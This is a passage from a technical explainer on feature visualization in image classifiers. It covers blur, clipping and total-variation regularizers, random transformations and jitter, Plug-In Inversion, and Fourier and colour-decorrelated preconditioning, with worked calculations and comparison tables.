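The step size η appears in the denominator of λ(f), so reducing it while keeping the blur fixed makes the regularization stronger. The blur removes as much as before, but each gradient step restores less. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* used this effect deliberately. One set of images combined a blur of radius 0.3 pixels after every step with decay of 0.001, and also set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. A second set used a smaller step size and slightly more blur. Many classes in the second set never reached 99% confidence,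 but the paper describes some of the pictures as clearer.

The effect of a very small blur depends on the software. For a width of 0.3 pixels, the formula predicts that the finest wave keeps 64% of its strength per step. But if the code samples the bell curve only at pixel centers, each neighbor gets a weight of 0.4% and the wave keeps about 98%. Over 100 steps this still reduces the wave to about a fifth of its original strength, but the regularization is much weaker than the nominal width suggests. Blurring a checkerboard once and measuring the remaining contrast is an easy way to check the blur's actual strength.

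### Four regularizers and a random search

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, compared four operations on a network nearly identical to AlexNet, with images of 227 by 227 pixels. They applied the operation r after adding the gradient:

x ← r(x + η · ∂s/∂x)

This order means that the newest ripples are filtered before anyone sees them. The four operations were:

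- L2 decay, r(x) = (1 − γ)·x.
- Gaussian blur of width σ. Because blurring is slower than the other operations, they allowed several steps between blurs. Widths combine as squares, so a blur of width 1 every fourth step does about as much as a blur of width 0.5 at every step.
- Clipping pixels with small norm. The program computes √(R² + G² + B²) for each pixel, measured from the average image, and sets the pixels below a chosen percentile to zero.
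- Clipping pixels with small contribution. The program sets to zero the pixels that matter least to the activation.

The clipping operations target background patterns that smoothing does not remove. These patterns appear because almost every pixel has some gradient, so the optimization fills the background with patterns that each raise the activation a little, even when one object accounts for most of the activation. Measuring each pixel's contribution exactly would require setting that pixel to zero and running the network again, over 50,000 times per step. Yosinski and colleagues instead estimated the contribution by multiplying each color value by its gradient, summing over the three colors and taking the absolute value, which needs only one backward pass.

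Each operation helped somewhat on its own, but strong decay made the optimization fail, and strong clipping of either kind made the images harder to interpret. Blurring suppressed the fine patterns. Combinations worked better, so Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and picked four that complemented each other. The last column of the table describes the images they produced for the class "gorilla".

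| Decay γ | Blur | Small-norm clipping | Small-contribution clipping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | width 0.5, every 4 steps | lowest 50% | none | a sparse set of important regions |
| 0.3 | none | lowest 20% | none | high-frequency patterns |
| 0.0001 | width 1.0, every 4 steps | none | none | low-frequency patterns |
| 0 | width 0.5, every 4 steps | none | lowest 90% | at most a tenth of the pixels left after each clipping |

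Yosinski and colleagues considered the third combination the best single choice and used it for most of their published images. It has the strongest blur, hardly any decay and no clipping, so the search supports blurring more than the other three operations. None of the four selected combinations used all the operations. The evidence is limited because they chose the settings by eye and picked many of the displayed images by hand. Choosing settings that produce recognizable pictures also favors those that match the researcher's expectations.

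Two observations suggest that the images still carry information from the network. First, some images of beetles had coherent structure more than 100 pixels across, which a blur one pixel wide cannot create. Second, one channel responded to both dog faces and flowers on a blanket in front of a webcam. The optimized images partly showed this, but the nine training photographs that activated the channel most strongly were all of dog faces.

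Yosinski and colleagues also tentatively propose a reason why the gradient contains too much fine detail. In the first layer, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five with the highest. To combine both kinds of signal, the second layer may need larger weights on the high-frequency filters. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those same weights, which would amplify its high frequencies. A penalty that rises with frequency would roughly compensate for this amplification.

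### Bilateral filtering

A bilateral filter is a blur that mostly stops at edges. It weights each neighbor by its distance, as a Gaussian blur does, and also by how similar its value is:

weight = exp(−distance²/2σ²) · exp(−difference²/2ρ²)

where ρ sets how large a difference counts as an edge. With ρ = 0.1, a neighbor that differs by 0.05 keeps 88% of its usual weight, so the filter averages away faint grain. A neighbor across a black-to-white edge differs by 1 and gets practically no weight, so the edge stays sharp.

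*Class visualization with bilateral filters* (Tyka, 2016) used this filter to visualize GoogLeNet classes such as "tarantula", "pelican" and "artichoke". Tyka credits Audun Øygard and Kyle McDonald as among the first to use filters like Gaussian blur as regularizers. The work shows attractive examples but no side-by-side comparison with an ordinary blur. According to *Feature Visualization*, the bilateral filter improves on blurring only slightly, and Tyka also shifted the image randomly during optimization, which reduces noise by itself.

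Judging from the formula, one reason for the modest gain may be that the filter preserves any large difference, whether or not it belongs to an object. A full-contrast checkerboard, for example, passes through almost unchanged. The filter therefore has to remove grain while it is still faint. If the learning rate is high enough for a ripple to exceed ρ within a few steps, the filter will preserve it. A bilateral filter thus needs smaller steps, or a start from nearly uniform gray instead of strong noise.

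### Choosing the strength

Too little regularization leaves fine grain or a regular grid that becomes obvious when the image is enlarged, and the objective climbs quickly to a very high value. Too much L2 decay gives a pale image close to the average, and the objective barely rises. Too much blur or squared-difference penalty gives soft blobs with washed-out edges. When an absolute-difference penalty goes wrong, it typically produces flat patches, sometimes with isolated spikes.

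The value of the objective is a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each layer of an AlexNet-type network with difference penalties of weight 0.5, 5 and 50. For the last layer, raising the weight from 0.5 to 50 increased the error in matching the activations only from 5.3% to 8.5%, and the heaviest penalty gave the most interpretable picture. With a much lower weight, the match was still very accurate but the image hardly resembled anything natural. For the first layer, the same increase in weight raised the error from 10% to 41%. They used 0.5 for the earliest layers and 50 for the deepest, preferring to judge the images by eye rather than minimize the error.

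For feature visualization, this suggests weaker smoothing in early layers, where channels often respond to fine stripes and textures. If a channel detects a pattern that repeats every three pixels, a strong blur removes the pattern the image should show. *Sparks of Explainability* argues more generally that frequency penalties suppress genuine features, including edges, and favors filtering the gradient instead of the image.

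A lower activation after regularization is not necessarily a problem. The classifier in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* had a median confidence of 60.3% across the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and 86.7% on those it classified correctly, so an optimized image at 90% already scores higher than most photographs. Repeating the optimization from the same random start, with the regularization weight raised tenfold each time, gives a series of images to compare. Features that appear at several weights are more credible than those that appear at only one.

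The same penalty can also act differently on different networks. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used total variation to visualize two classifiers trained on small photographs. The images for VGG-16 showed clear contours, such as an airplane's wings and a deer's antlers, while those for ResNet-18 were blurrier. They attribute the difference to the features that the networks extract. But a fixed penalty has a stronger effect on a network with smaller gradients, which also causes blur. Comparing the networks over a range of penalty weights would help separate the two explanations.

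### Penalties in recent work

Researchers still use these penalties, now mostly alongside other remedies. *VITAL* (2025), which mainly relies on matching the statistics of real images, adds total variation and L2 terms to remove leftover noise when it visualizes intermediate neurons of a ResNet-50. Szokalski and Modrzejewski apply total variation both to the pixels and to the compressed representation that their diffusion model decodes into an image. The latter works because the representation keeps much of the image's spatial layout, so neighboring values in it still belong to neighboring parts of the image.

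Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, visualized features of a sparse autoencoder that took its input from the last layer before the classification step of a ResNet-18 with ten classes. For feature number l, with activation φₗ, the objective was

φₗ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂·TV(x)

where TV is the total variation with β = 1. At each step the program also padded the image with 16 gray pixels, shifted it randomly by up to 8 pixels, scaled and rotated it slightly, and cropped it to 224 by 224. For a feature associated with golf balls, the noise first turned into round shapes and then into objects with a golf ball's dimpled surface. The dimples show that the penalties left room for fairly fine texture. But the random transformations ran in every step alongside both penalties, so Flovik's images do not reveal how much of the noise the penalties removed.

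## Shifting, scaling and rotating the image during optimization

Transformation robustness reduces noise indirectly, by randomly shifting, scaling and rotating the image slightly during optimization. The objective must stay high under these transformations, and much of the noise fails that requirement. Olah and colleagues report in *Feature Visualization* that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a general regularizer against high frequencies.

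### Averaging the objective over random transformations

Write t for a transformation that the program draws at random, such as a shift of three pixels to the left. The optimizer then maximizes

S(x) = E[ s(t(x)) ]

instead of s(x), where E is the average over all the transformations the program might draw. Computing this average exactly would take far too long. With 33 possible shifts in each direction, 5 sizes and 11 angles, a single step would need almost 60,000 passes through the network. The program therefore draws one t at each step and follows the gradient of s(t(x)). Each step gives only a rough estimate of the right direction, but the errors mostly cancel over several hundred steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote the method in this form for shifts, with a new shift at every iteration. A blog tutorial, *Feature visualisation* (2018), suggests optimizing several transformed copies at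 once, which makes the estimate steadier but requires more computation per step.

Shifting, scaling and rotating only move pixels or interpolate between them, so backpropagation can carry the gradient through these transformations to the original image. For example, if the program shifts the image three pixels to the left, it computes the gradient for the shifted image, moves that gradient three pixels to the right, and adds it to the original image.

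### Why random shifts cancel the grid

Random shifting, or jitter, dates back to Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka's work on DeepDream in 2015. It counteracts the grid that strides and pooling leave in the gradient, because the grid stays fixed to the network's input frame while the image moves. In the earlier example of a layer with a stride of 2, the pixels of a row received gradient in the proportions 2, 1, 2, 1. If the program shifts the row by one pixel in half of the steps, every pixel receives 2 in about half of the steps and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.5. In two dimensions, the proportions 4, 2, 2 and 1 average out to 2.25 for every pixel.

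The same argument works for any pattern in the gradient. Let g(x) be the gradient of s at the image x, and let Tₐ shift an image by a pixels. The gradient of s(Tₐx) with respect to x is T₋ₐ g(Tₐx). If the objective is close to linear over the range of shifts, g(Tₐx) is about the same as g(x), and the average gradient becomes

∇S(x) ≈ Σₐ p(a) · T₋ₐ g(x)

where p(a) is the probability of each shift. This is the original gradient, smoothed with the distribution of shifts as weights. If the program chooses among n neighboring positions with equal probability, the smoothing multiplies a wave that repeats every P pixels by

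|sin(πn/P)| / (n · sin(π/P))

which for n = 2 is simply cos(π/P). The table gives this factor for a wave along the direction of the shift.

| Period of the wave | Jitter over 2 positions | Over 4 positions | Over 16 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 pixels | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 20 pixels | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 100 pixels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

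Jitter over two positions removes the finest ripple and leaves broad structure almost unchanged. A second layer with a stride of 2 can add a grid with a period of 4 pixels, and removing that grid takes jitter over four positions. Jitter smooths only the new gradient, so shapes already in the image do not fade as they would if the image were blurred at every step.

The last column shows where the approximation fails. If it held for jitter over 16 positions, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels would lose three-quarters of its gradient, and the images would look heavily blurred. But Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter generally made their images crisper, particularly in activation maximization. Their explanation is that jitter offsets the strong downsampling in a network's early layers by interpolating between pixels during backpropagation.

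The formula also doesn't account for how the network's gradient changes as the image moves. If an eye in the image moves five pixels to the right, the part of the gradient that sharpens the eye largely moves with it, and shifting the gradient back returns that part to where it was. In a network that treated all positions exactly alike, g(Tₐx) would equal Tₐg(x), and averaging would change nothing. Real networks fall between this case and the formula's case, where the gradient stays fixed as the image moves. Jitter smooths patterns tied to the input frame, such as the grid, but mostly preserves those that move with the image content.

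When the image shifts at random between two positions, the finest ripple changes sign at random from step to step, so it doesn't cancel completely. After 512 steps, it typically adds up to about 23 steps' worth (the square root of 512), compared with 512 steps' worth if the image stays still.

Randomly shifting the image (jitter) does not remove a fine texture that activates the network at any position, because the gradient that reinforces the texture shifts with the image. This may be one reason Fort and Whitaker found that random shifts and added noise were not enough on their own.

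### What scaling and rotation add

Scaling changes the spacing of a pattern, and rotation changes its direction. After a 5% enlargement, stripes that repeated every 4 pixels repeat every 4.2 pixels. Over 40 pixels, they drift about half a cycle out of step with the original. A pattern that has to line up with the network's filters over that distance therefore loses much of its effect, while an object such as a snout still looks like a snout after the same enlargement. Rotating the image by 5 degrees about its center leaves the center in place but moves a point 100 pixels away by almost 9 pixels, so different parts of the image shift by different amounts in the same step.

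Both operations also need color values between the original pixel centers, which the program interpolates. The value halfway between a black and a white pixel is gray, so a checkerboard of single pixels partly disappears before it reaches the network. Interpolation thus blurs the network's input mildly and unevenly. This weakens the gradient for new fine patterns but does not erase noise that was in the image from the start.

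### The 2017 sequence and the software defaults

For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues applied six operations at every step, in this order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

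The padding prevents artifacts at the edges. Shifting and rotating push some pixels out of the frame and leave gaps on the opposite side. Without padding, pixels near the border would be missing from the network's input in many steps, so they would receive less gradient than those in the middle.

Most people who use these transformations get them from a library. Google Research released Lucid, which builds on DeepDream, alongside *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Lucent is its PyTorch counterpart. The table compares the 2017 sequence with Lucent's default list and a deliberately strong list from Lucid's tutorial.

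| Operation | 2017 sequence | Lucent default | Strong list in Lucid's tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 16 pixels | 12 pixels of mid-gray | 16 pixels |
| First shift | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Scale | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.80 to 1.19 |
| Rotation | −5° to 5° | −10° to 10° | −10° to 9° |
| Second shift | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Final crop | yes | no | no |

Compared with the 2017 sequence, Lucent's default list halves the shifts and doubles the ranges of scale and rotation. Within their ranges, both libraries draw small angles more often than large ones. Lucent's list of angles contains five extra zeros, so the image stays upright in 6 of 26 draws. In Lucid's strong list, over two-thirds of the draws lie between −2 and 1 degrees. Lucent applies its list unless the user supplies another, so even images made with the default settings are regularized this way. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a study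 of how reliable feature visualizations are, used Lucent's standard list and added a central crop to 224 by 224 pixels.

Settings with the same name can differ in strength. In Lucent's documentation, a jitter of d shifts the image by up to d pixels in either direction, while in Mahendran and Vedaldi's formula, a jitter of T shifts it by 0 to T − 1 pixels, about half that range. The 2018 blog tutorial lists rotations of up to 8 degrees, but its code converts degrees to radians with π/360 instead of π/180, so the image rotates by at most 4 degrees. Applying the transformation to a test image reveals such differences.

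Lucid's tutorial also gives a rough idea of how much the transformations reduce activation. It optimizes one channel of GoogLeNet for 512 steps under several settings. The objective reached 2,420 without transformations, 1,853 (23% lower) with a jitter of 2, and roughly half the untransformed value with the strong list (1,196) and with Lucid's defaults (1,151). These are single runs on one channel, and they don't show whether the lost activation came from noise or from the feature itself. A fairer comparison would pass the finished images through the network without any transformation.

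The evidence that small transformations suffice is also confounded. A Lucid notebook that reproduces diagrams from *Feature Visualization* jitters the image by a single pixel, scales it by up to about 10% and rotates it by up to 5 degrees. But the notebook uses the Fourier and color-decorrelated parameterization only for the transformations, not for the noisy image or the frequency penalties. Part of the improvement in that comparison may therefore come from the parameterization.

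Turning the transformations off can also make the optimization fail. In an example in Lucent's documentation, the first attempt without them fails, and a second with stronger starting noise works. The documentation attributes the gray images that users sometimes get to the optimizer finding no better image near its starting point, especially without transformations. A gray result is therefore weak evidence that a channel detects nothing.

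### When a transformation removes the feature

Random transformations are appropriate when small changes of position, size or angle should not affect the unit's response, but for many units they do. If a unit responds only to lines at a certain angle, strong rotation pushes the optimizer towards an image that activates the unit at many angles, which may hide the preference the researcher wanted to find. For example, Szokalski and Modrzejewski found a diagonal feature in a diffusion model, and rotation by 45 degrees would turn a diagonal stroke into a vertical or horizontal one.

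The position of a pattern matters most when the objective is a single unit instead of a whole channel. A channel average changes little when a pattern moves, because another unit in the channel responds to it. A single unit in an early layer takes input from a small window, and a shift of 16 pixels can move much of the pattern out of that window. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) reports that the strong jitter in the 2017 settings did not reliably produce images with a high activation at the center unit. The study used no jitter for two early blocks of the network, 4 pixels for the next part of the network and 16 for the rest, with the second shift always half the first. Reducing the jitter made the images somewhat less readable.

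Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared four strengths on individual channels of their diffusion model:

| Level | Jitter | Rotation | Scale setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | 1 | 5° | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 15° | 1.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 45° | 1.8 |

Level 1 gave the best image in most comparisons. Level 0 left dense, repeating high-frequency patterns, and levels 2 and 3 usually washed out the structure. But one channel looked best at level 2, and another changed under strong transformations from a muddy picture resembling a crowd to a clear cable-like structure, which matched the channel's dataset examples. A researcher who tried only the mild setting would have drawn a wrong or at least incomplete conclusion about this channel.

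The levels raise jitter, rotation and scale together, so the comparison does not show which one caused the damage or exposed the cables. Changing one transformation at a time would show this. If a unit might be sensitive to orientation, it makes sense to turn off rotation and keep the jitter, which still cancels the grid. If a unit might detect fine stripes, it makes sense to reduce scaling first.

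### Plug-In Inversion

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) write in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that deeper models generally need more and stronger transformations. In their experience, the 2017 method fails on modern architectures no matter how many transformations they add.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) had reported more success in *Plug-In Inversion*, with a wider set of random changes and no penalty terms. Their method makes an image of a class by minimizing the classification loss for that class. It combines five components:

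- Jitter shifts the image randomly at each step.
- ColorShift replaces each color channel x by σx − μ, with σ drawn at random between about 0.37 and 2.7 and μ between −1 and 1. This changes the contrast and brightness of red, green and blue separately.
- Ensembling averages the loss over up to 32 copies of the image with different color shifts.
- Centering optimizes a small patch first and then adds a border of random noise, so that the image grows outward.
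- Zoom starts at a low resolution and enlarges the result in stages.

For a final image of 224 by 224 pixels, the program starts with 28 by 28 pixels of noise. In the first of seven stages, it enlarges this patch to 42 by 42, surrounds it with noise to make a 56 by 56 image and optimizes for 400 steps. Each later stage adds 28 pixels to the width and height. The whole run takes 2,800 steps, or nearly 90,000 image evaluations with 32 copies per step. Ghiasi and colleagues found that one or two copies gave satisfactory images, which helps when a large model leaves little memory free.

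They chose the settings on an ordinary ResNet-50 and used them unchanged on dozens of other networks, including vision transformers and networks built from fully connected layers (MLPs). To measure the results, they made one image for each ImageNet class and had a range of other classifiers label the images. Their baseline, which they call DeepDream, uses L2 and total variation penalties.

| Network visualized | Method | Other classifiers name the intended class | Inception Score |
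|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-32, a transformer | Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% | 28.2 |
| | DeepDream | 35.2% | 2.7 |
| ResMLP 36, an MLP | Plug-In Inversion | 49.2% | 6.8 |
| | DeepDream | 51.3% | 3.3 |

The transformer result is strong because patterns that exploit one network's quirks should mostly fail on others, and every classifier other than the visualized network did better on the Plug-In Inversion images. For the MLP, the two methods gave about equal accuracy. Ghiasi and colleagues stress that penalty weights need careful tuning for each network, so unsuitable weights may explain some of the baseline's weakness on the transformer.

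How much each component contributes is less certain because the comparisons consist of example images. In one comparison, images made without ColorShift were noisy at low total variation weights and blurry at high ones. With ColorShift, the weight hardly mattered, and the penalty could be left out. But this test used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and Engstrom and colleagues found that such networks can give readable images without any regularizer. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that random colors force the optimizer to find meaningful shapes because natural colors alone no longer produce a high score. This is a conjecture, though ColorShift did work better than the random flips, crops, grayscale conversion and milder color changes they also tried.

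The method also makes the images harder to interpret. Centering puts the main content in the middle of the picture, so its position there is not evidence about the network. The colors are unreliable too, because the optimization favors an image that works under many color shifts. The 2017 sequence is a better choice for finding out whether a channel responds to orange or to a particular part of the frame.

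### Visualizing concept vectors

The standard transformations remain in use, including for targets other than single channels. *Probing the Probes*, from November 2025, used Lucent's defaults to visualize concept activation vectors in a ResNet-50. The researchers, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, maximized

f(x) · v / ‖f(x)‖

where f(x) is the layer's activations and v is the concept vector. Dividing by the size of the activations rewards an image for matching the direction of v, so simply exciting the layer more strongly does not help.

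Researchers usually obtain a concept vector by training a linear classifier, or probe, to separate the activations of photographs with and without the concept. The images showed that these probes can also respond to an object's usual surroundings, a problem that was not visible in their accuracy figures. The image for an ordinary "car" probe, for example, contained vegetation and stretches of road. Probes trained to match the object's outline produced images of cars with less road, boats with less water and horses with less grass. Real photographs that strongly activated the "car" probes showed the same difference, so the transformations probably did not cause it.

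Some probes for "building" also relied on the upper corners of the photograph, possibly as a sign of sky and so of an outdoor scene. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this by mapping the regions that influenced the probe, and report that other visualization methods do not easily detect it. They suspect that the network can locate the corners because of effects at the edge of its input. By default, Lucent surrounds the image with gray and moves it around at every step, which disturbs those edges and may have helped to hide this cue.

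## Optimizing in Fourier space with decorrelated colors

Penalties and random transformations change the objective that the optimizer maximizes, while another approach changes only the direction of each step. In this approach, the optimizer usually works on the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels, with the coefficients scaled so that broad patterns grow faster than fine ones. A similar change of variables decorrelates the colors. The method grew out of earlier attempts to remove high frequencies from the gradient before they reached the image.

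### Filtering the gradient

*Feature Visualization* credits Audun Øygard with introducing gradient blurring, which smooths the gradient before adding it to the image, in 2015. Øygard's surviving code, in *deepdraw mixing classes*, instead adds the gradient first and then blurs the whole image, and Øygard describes the same order in *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016). The width of the blur falls from 2.5 pixels to 0.3 over 500 rounds. At a width of 2.5, a wave that repeats every 20 pixels loses over a quarter of its strength with each blur, so only very broad shapes can build up at first, and detail appears as the blur narrows.

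Blurring the gradient limits high frequencies less than blurring the image does. The earlier calculation showed that an image blur of width 1 limits the finest wave to about one step's worth. A gradient blur of the same width lets only 0.7% of the wave through at each step, but nothing removes it afterwards, so under a steady gradient it would add up to about 18 steps' worth after 2,560 steps. Olah and colleagues therefore doubt that filtering the gradient is really a regularizer. It slows the growth of high frequencies but still lets them form if the gradient keeps adding them.

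Alexander Mordvintsev took the idea further in *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, a 2016 notebook that the GitHub user izgzhen reposted in 2018. Mordvintsev's reason for leaving the image alone was speed. Blurring the image suppresses high frequencies until the low ones catch up, which takes many steps, so the notebook strengthens the low frequencies of the gradient instead. It does this with a Laplacian pyramid, which splits an image into bands of detail:

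1. Blur the gradient and keep every second row and column.
2. Enlarge the result to the original size and subtract it from the gradient. The difference is the band with the finest detail.
3. Repeat both operations on the smaller copy, four times in all. This gives four bands of detail and a small, blurred remainder.
4. Divide each of the five parts by its own typical size (the root mean square).
5. Enlarge the parts and add them together again.

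The division makes the finest and coarsest bands of the gradient equally strong, even if the finest was ten times as strong before. In the notebook, applying this to GoogLeNet for ten steps at each of three image sizes produced a smooth, colorful image in a few seconds. However, the division keeps the steps at full size even when the gradient becomes small, so the image does not settle at a maximum unless the program also reduces the step size.

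### From filtered gradients to preconditioning

According to *Feature Visualization*, Mordvintsev found that normalizing the gradient's frequencies had a radical effect, and Olah then reinterpreted the normalization as adaptive gradient descent in a different basis. This is called preconditioning in optimization theory, and it rescales the directions in which an optimizer moves without changing the objective.

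The connection with image parameterization takes two lines of algebra. Suppose the optimizer changes a list of numbers z, and a fixed matrix A turns them into the image, x = Az. Write g for the pixel gradient ∂s/∂x. By the chain rule, the gradient for z is Aᵀg, so a step of size η changes z by ηAᵀg. The image then changes by

Δx = A · (ηAᵀg) = η · AAᵀg

Plain gradient ascent on the pixels would change the image by ηg. Optimizing z is therefore the same as optimizing the pixels with a gradient multiplied by AAᵀ. Blurring the gradient also multiplies it by a matrix of this form. Two blurs of width σ/√2 in a row equal one blur of width σ, so blurring the gradient with width σ has the same effect as optimizing an image z and blurring it with width σ/√2 before passing it to the network.

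If A is invertible, AAᵀg is zero only where g is zero, so the objective has the same maxima as before. A small enough step still raises the objective, because the rate of increase is g · AAᵀg, which equals the squared length of Aᵀg. Multiplying by AAᵀ does change how fast the image moves in each direction.

Olah and colleagues suggest choosing A so that the numbers in z are decorrelated and whitened for natural images, meaning that they don't vary together and all have the same variance. AAᵀ is then the covariance matrix of the pixels. Two neighboring pixels show what this does. Let each have a variance of 1 and let their correlation be 0.9, which is typical of neighbors in a photograph. If the gradient is (1, −0.8), plain ascent makes the first pixel brighter and the second darker, which is the beginning of a checkerboard. Multiplying by the covariance gives

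(1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−0.8), 0.9 · 1 + 1 · (−0.8)) = (0.28, 0.10)

and both pixels become brighter.

This happens because the gradient is the sum of a shared part, (0.1, 0.1), and an opposing part, (0.9, −0.9), and the covariance matrix multiplies the shared part by 1.9 and the opposing part by 0.1. Neighboring pixels in photographs mostly rise and fall together, so the preconditioner amplifies shared changes and shrinks opposing ones. This also counteracts the problem Tanay and Griffin found in linear classifiers, which can put large weights on directions in which the data hardly vary.

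In the short run, the preconditioned direction raises the objective only about half as fast as the plain gradient for a step of the same length in pixel values (0.67 against 1.28). Which direction is steepest depends on how we measure the length of a step. The plain gradient is steepest if we use the sum of squared pixel changes, and the preconditioned direction is steepest if we measure in the decorrelated numbers z. If we instead limit the largest change to any single pixel, the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient, which Goodfellow and colleagues used for their attack. *Feature Visualization* compares the three and finds that the preconditioned direction contains less high-frequency detail than the plain gradient, while the sign direction contains more. The optimizer Adam, applied directly to pixels, moves every pixel by roughly the same amount, so its steps are close to the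 sign direction, which may make the grain worse.

### Why waves, and why one over the frequency

A 224 by 224 pixel image has over 50,000 positions, so a full covariance matrix for them would have about 2.5 billion entries for each color. The Fourier transform makes this matrix unnecessary if correlations between pixels are the same everywhere in the image. For example, a pixel would be as correlated with its left neighbor near the top as near the bottom.

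To see why, take a single row of N pixels that wraps around at the ends, and shift every photograph in a collection by a pixels. If the statistics are the same everywhere, all averages over the collection stay the same. But the shift multiplies the coefficient F(u), for the wave that repeats u times along the row, by exp(−2πiua/N). It therefore multiplies the average of F(u) times the complex conjugate of F(v), which measures how the two waves vary together, by

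exp(−2πi(u − v)a/N)

An average that stays the same for every shift a must be zero unless u = v, so different waves are uncorrelated. *Feature Visualization* makes the equivalent argument with convolutions and calls the coefficients independent, which is a little too strong because uncorrelated coefficients can still depend on each other. An edge, for example, requires many waves with matching phases. Shift invariance is also only approximately true of photographs, which often have sky at the top and ground at the bottom.

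In the two-pixel example, the shared part and the opposing part are the two Fourier waves that fit on two pixels. Each wave still needs the right factor. In photographs, the power of a wave falls off roughly as 1/f², so its magnitude falls off roughly as 1/f. The program therefore multiplies each coefficient by 1/f before the inverse Fourier transform, so that coefficients of equal size in z produce an image with roughly the spectrum of a photograph.

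The scaling changes the steps that gradient ascent takes. An unscaled Fourier transform rotates the space of images, so AAᵀ is the identity matrix up to a constant factor, and plain gradient ascent takes the same steps as it would on pixels. With the scaling, the factor 1/f applies twice, once when the gradient is passed back to z and once when the change in z is converted into a change in the image. The table compares a wave that repeats once across the image with one that repeats 64 times, assuming the pixel gradient is equally strong at both.

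| Optimizer and parameterization | Change in the broad wave relative to the fine one |
|---|---|
| Plain ascent on pixels | 1 to 1 |
| Plain ascent on unscaled Fourier coefficients | 1 to 1 |
| Plain ascent on scaled coefficients | 4,096 to 1 |
| Adam on scaled coefficients | about 64 to 1 |

Adam gives a smaller ratio because it divides each coefficient's step by the recent size of that coefficient's gradient. This cancels the factor of 1/f that the gradient picks up during backpropagation to z, leaving only the 1/f applied when z is converted to the image. It also cancels most of any high-frequency excess in the network's own gradient. So with Adam, the ratio stays at 64 to 1 even if the gradient is far stronger at the fine wave, as long as it keeps pointing in the same direction.

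The ratio of 64 to 1 applies to individual waves, and there are many more fine waves than broad ones. Each band covers double the frequencies of the one before and has four times as many waves. With 1/f scaling, each of these waves has half the magnitude and a quarter of the energy, so every band has the same total energy. A photograph with a 1/f² power spectrum divides its energy in the same way. Mordvintsev's pyramid also gives each band of the gradient the same strength. *Feature Visualization* describes the pyramid as a kind of adaptive learning rate. Adam on scaled coefficients works similarly, but it equalizes individual coefficients over recent steps rather than whole bands within a single step.

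Lucent calls the exponent the decay power and sets it to 1 by default. A Lucid notebook draws random images with decay powers of 1, 1.5 and 2. It reduces the strength of the random coefficients by a factor of 20 when the decay power goes from 1 to 2, since the low frequencies would otherwise dominate the image. With a decay power of 2, Adam would favor the broad wave by about 4,096 to 1. That would give softer images, which may suit a deep layer but could hide the fine stripes that an early layer detects.

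### Decorrelating the colors

The Fourier transform removes correlations between positions but not between the red, green and blue values at one position. A bright spot in a photograph is usually bright in all three. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and used them to decorrelate the colors as well.

Let C be the 3 by 3 covariance matrix of the three color values. The program needs a matrix M with MMᵀ = C, which is a kind of square root. It multiplies three uncorrelated values at each pixel by M to get red, green and blue. The GitHub user ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, a program partly adapted from Lucid, lists the values for ImageNet:

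| | Brightness | Orange to blue | Magenta to green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Green | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Blue | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.03 |

The column names describe what each value does. Raising the first makes a pixel brighter in all three colors, raising the second adds red and removes blue, and raising the third mainly removes green. Multiplying M by its transpose gives a correlation of about 0.91 between red and green, 0.91 between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue. Brightness varies most in photographs, so its column is about 3.6 times as long as the second and 7.5 times as long as the third. Adam therefore changes brightness faster than hue by roughly these factors, and plain gradient ascent does so by roughly their squares, 13 and 56.

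Without this matrix, a gradient step changes each color channel independently. Suppose the gradient at some pixel is 1 for red, −0.8 for green and 0 for blue. A plain step adds red and removes green, and if neighboring pixels have other combinations, the image fills with saturated, multicolored grain. If the gradient is first multiplied by C, the step raises all three colors, in the proportions 1 to 0.43 to 0.27, so the pixel becomes brighter with a tinge of red. Optimization can still produce a strongly colored image, but only if the gradient points toward that hue for many steps.

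*Feature Visualization* mentions a Cholesky decomposition, which gives a triangular M, but the matrix in Lucid's code is not triangular, and its variable name refers to a singular value decomposition. Alexander Chebykin asked about this in *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, a 2020 discussion thread, and found that Lucid's matrix reproduces the covariance he had measured, up to a constant factor. Both decompositions give valid square roots of the covariance matrix. The choice makes no difference for plain gradient ascent, because the step depends on M only through MMᵀ. It makes some difference with Adam, because Adam rescales each of the three values separately and the two decompositions define those values differently.

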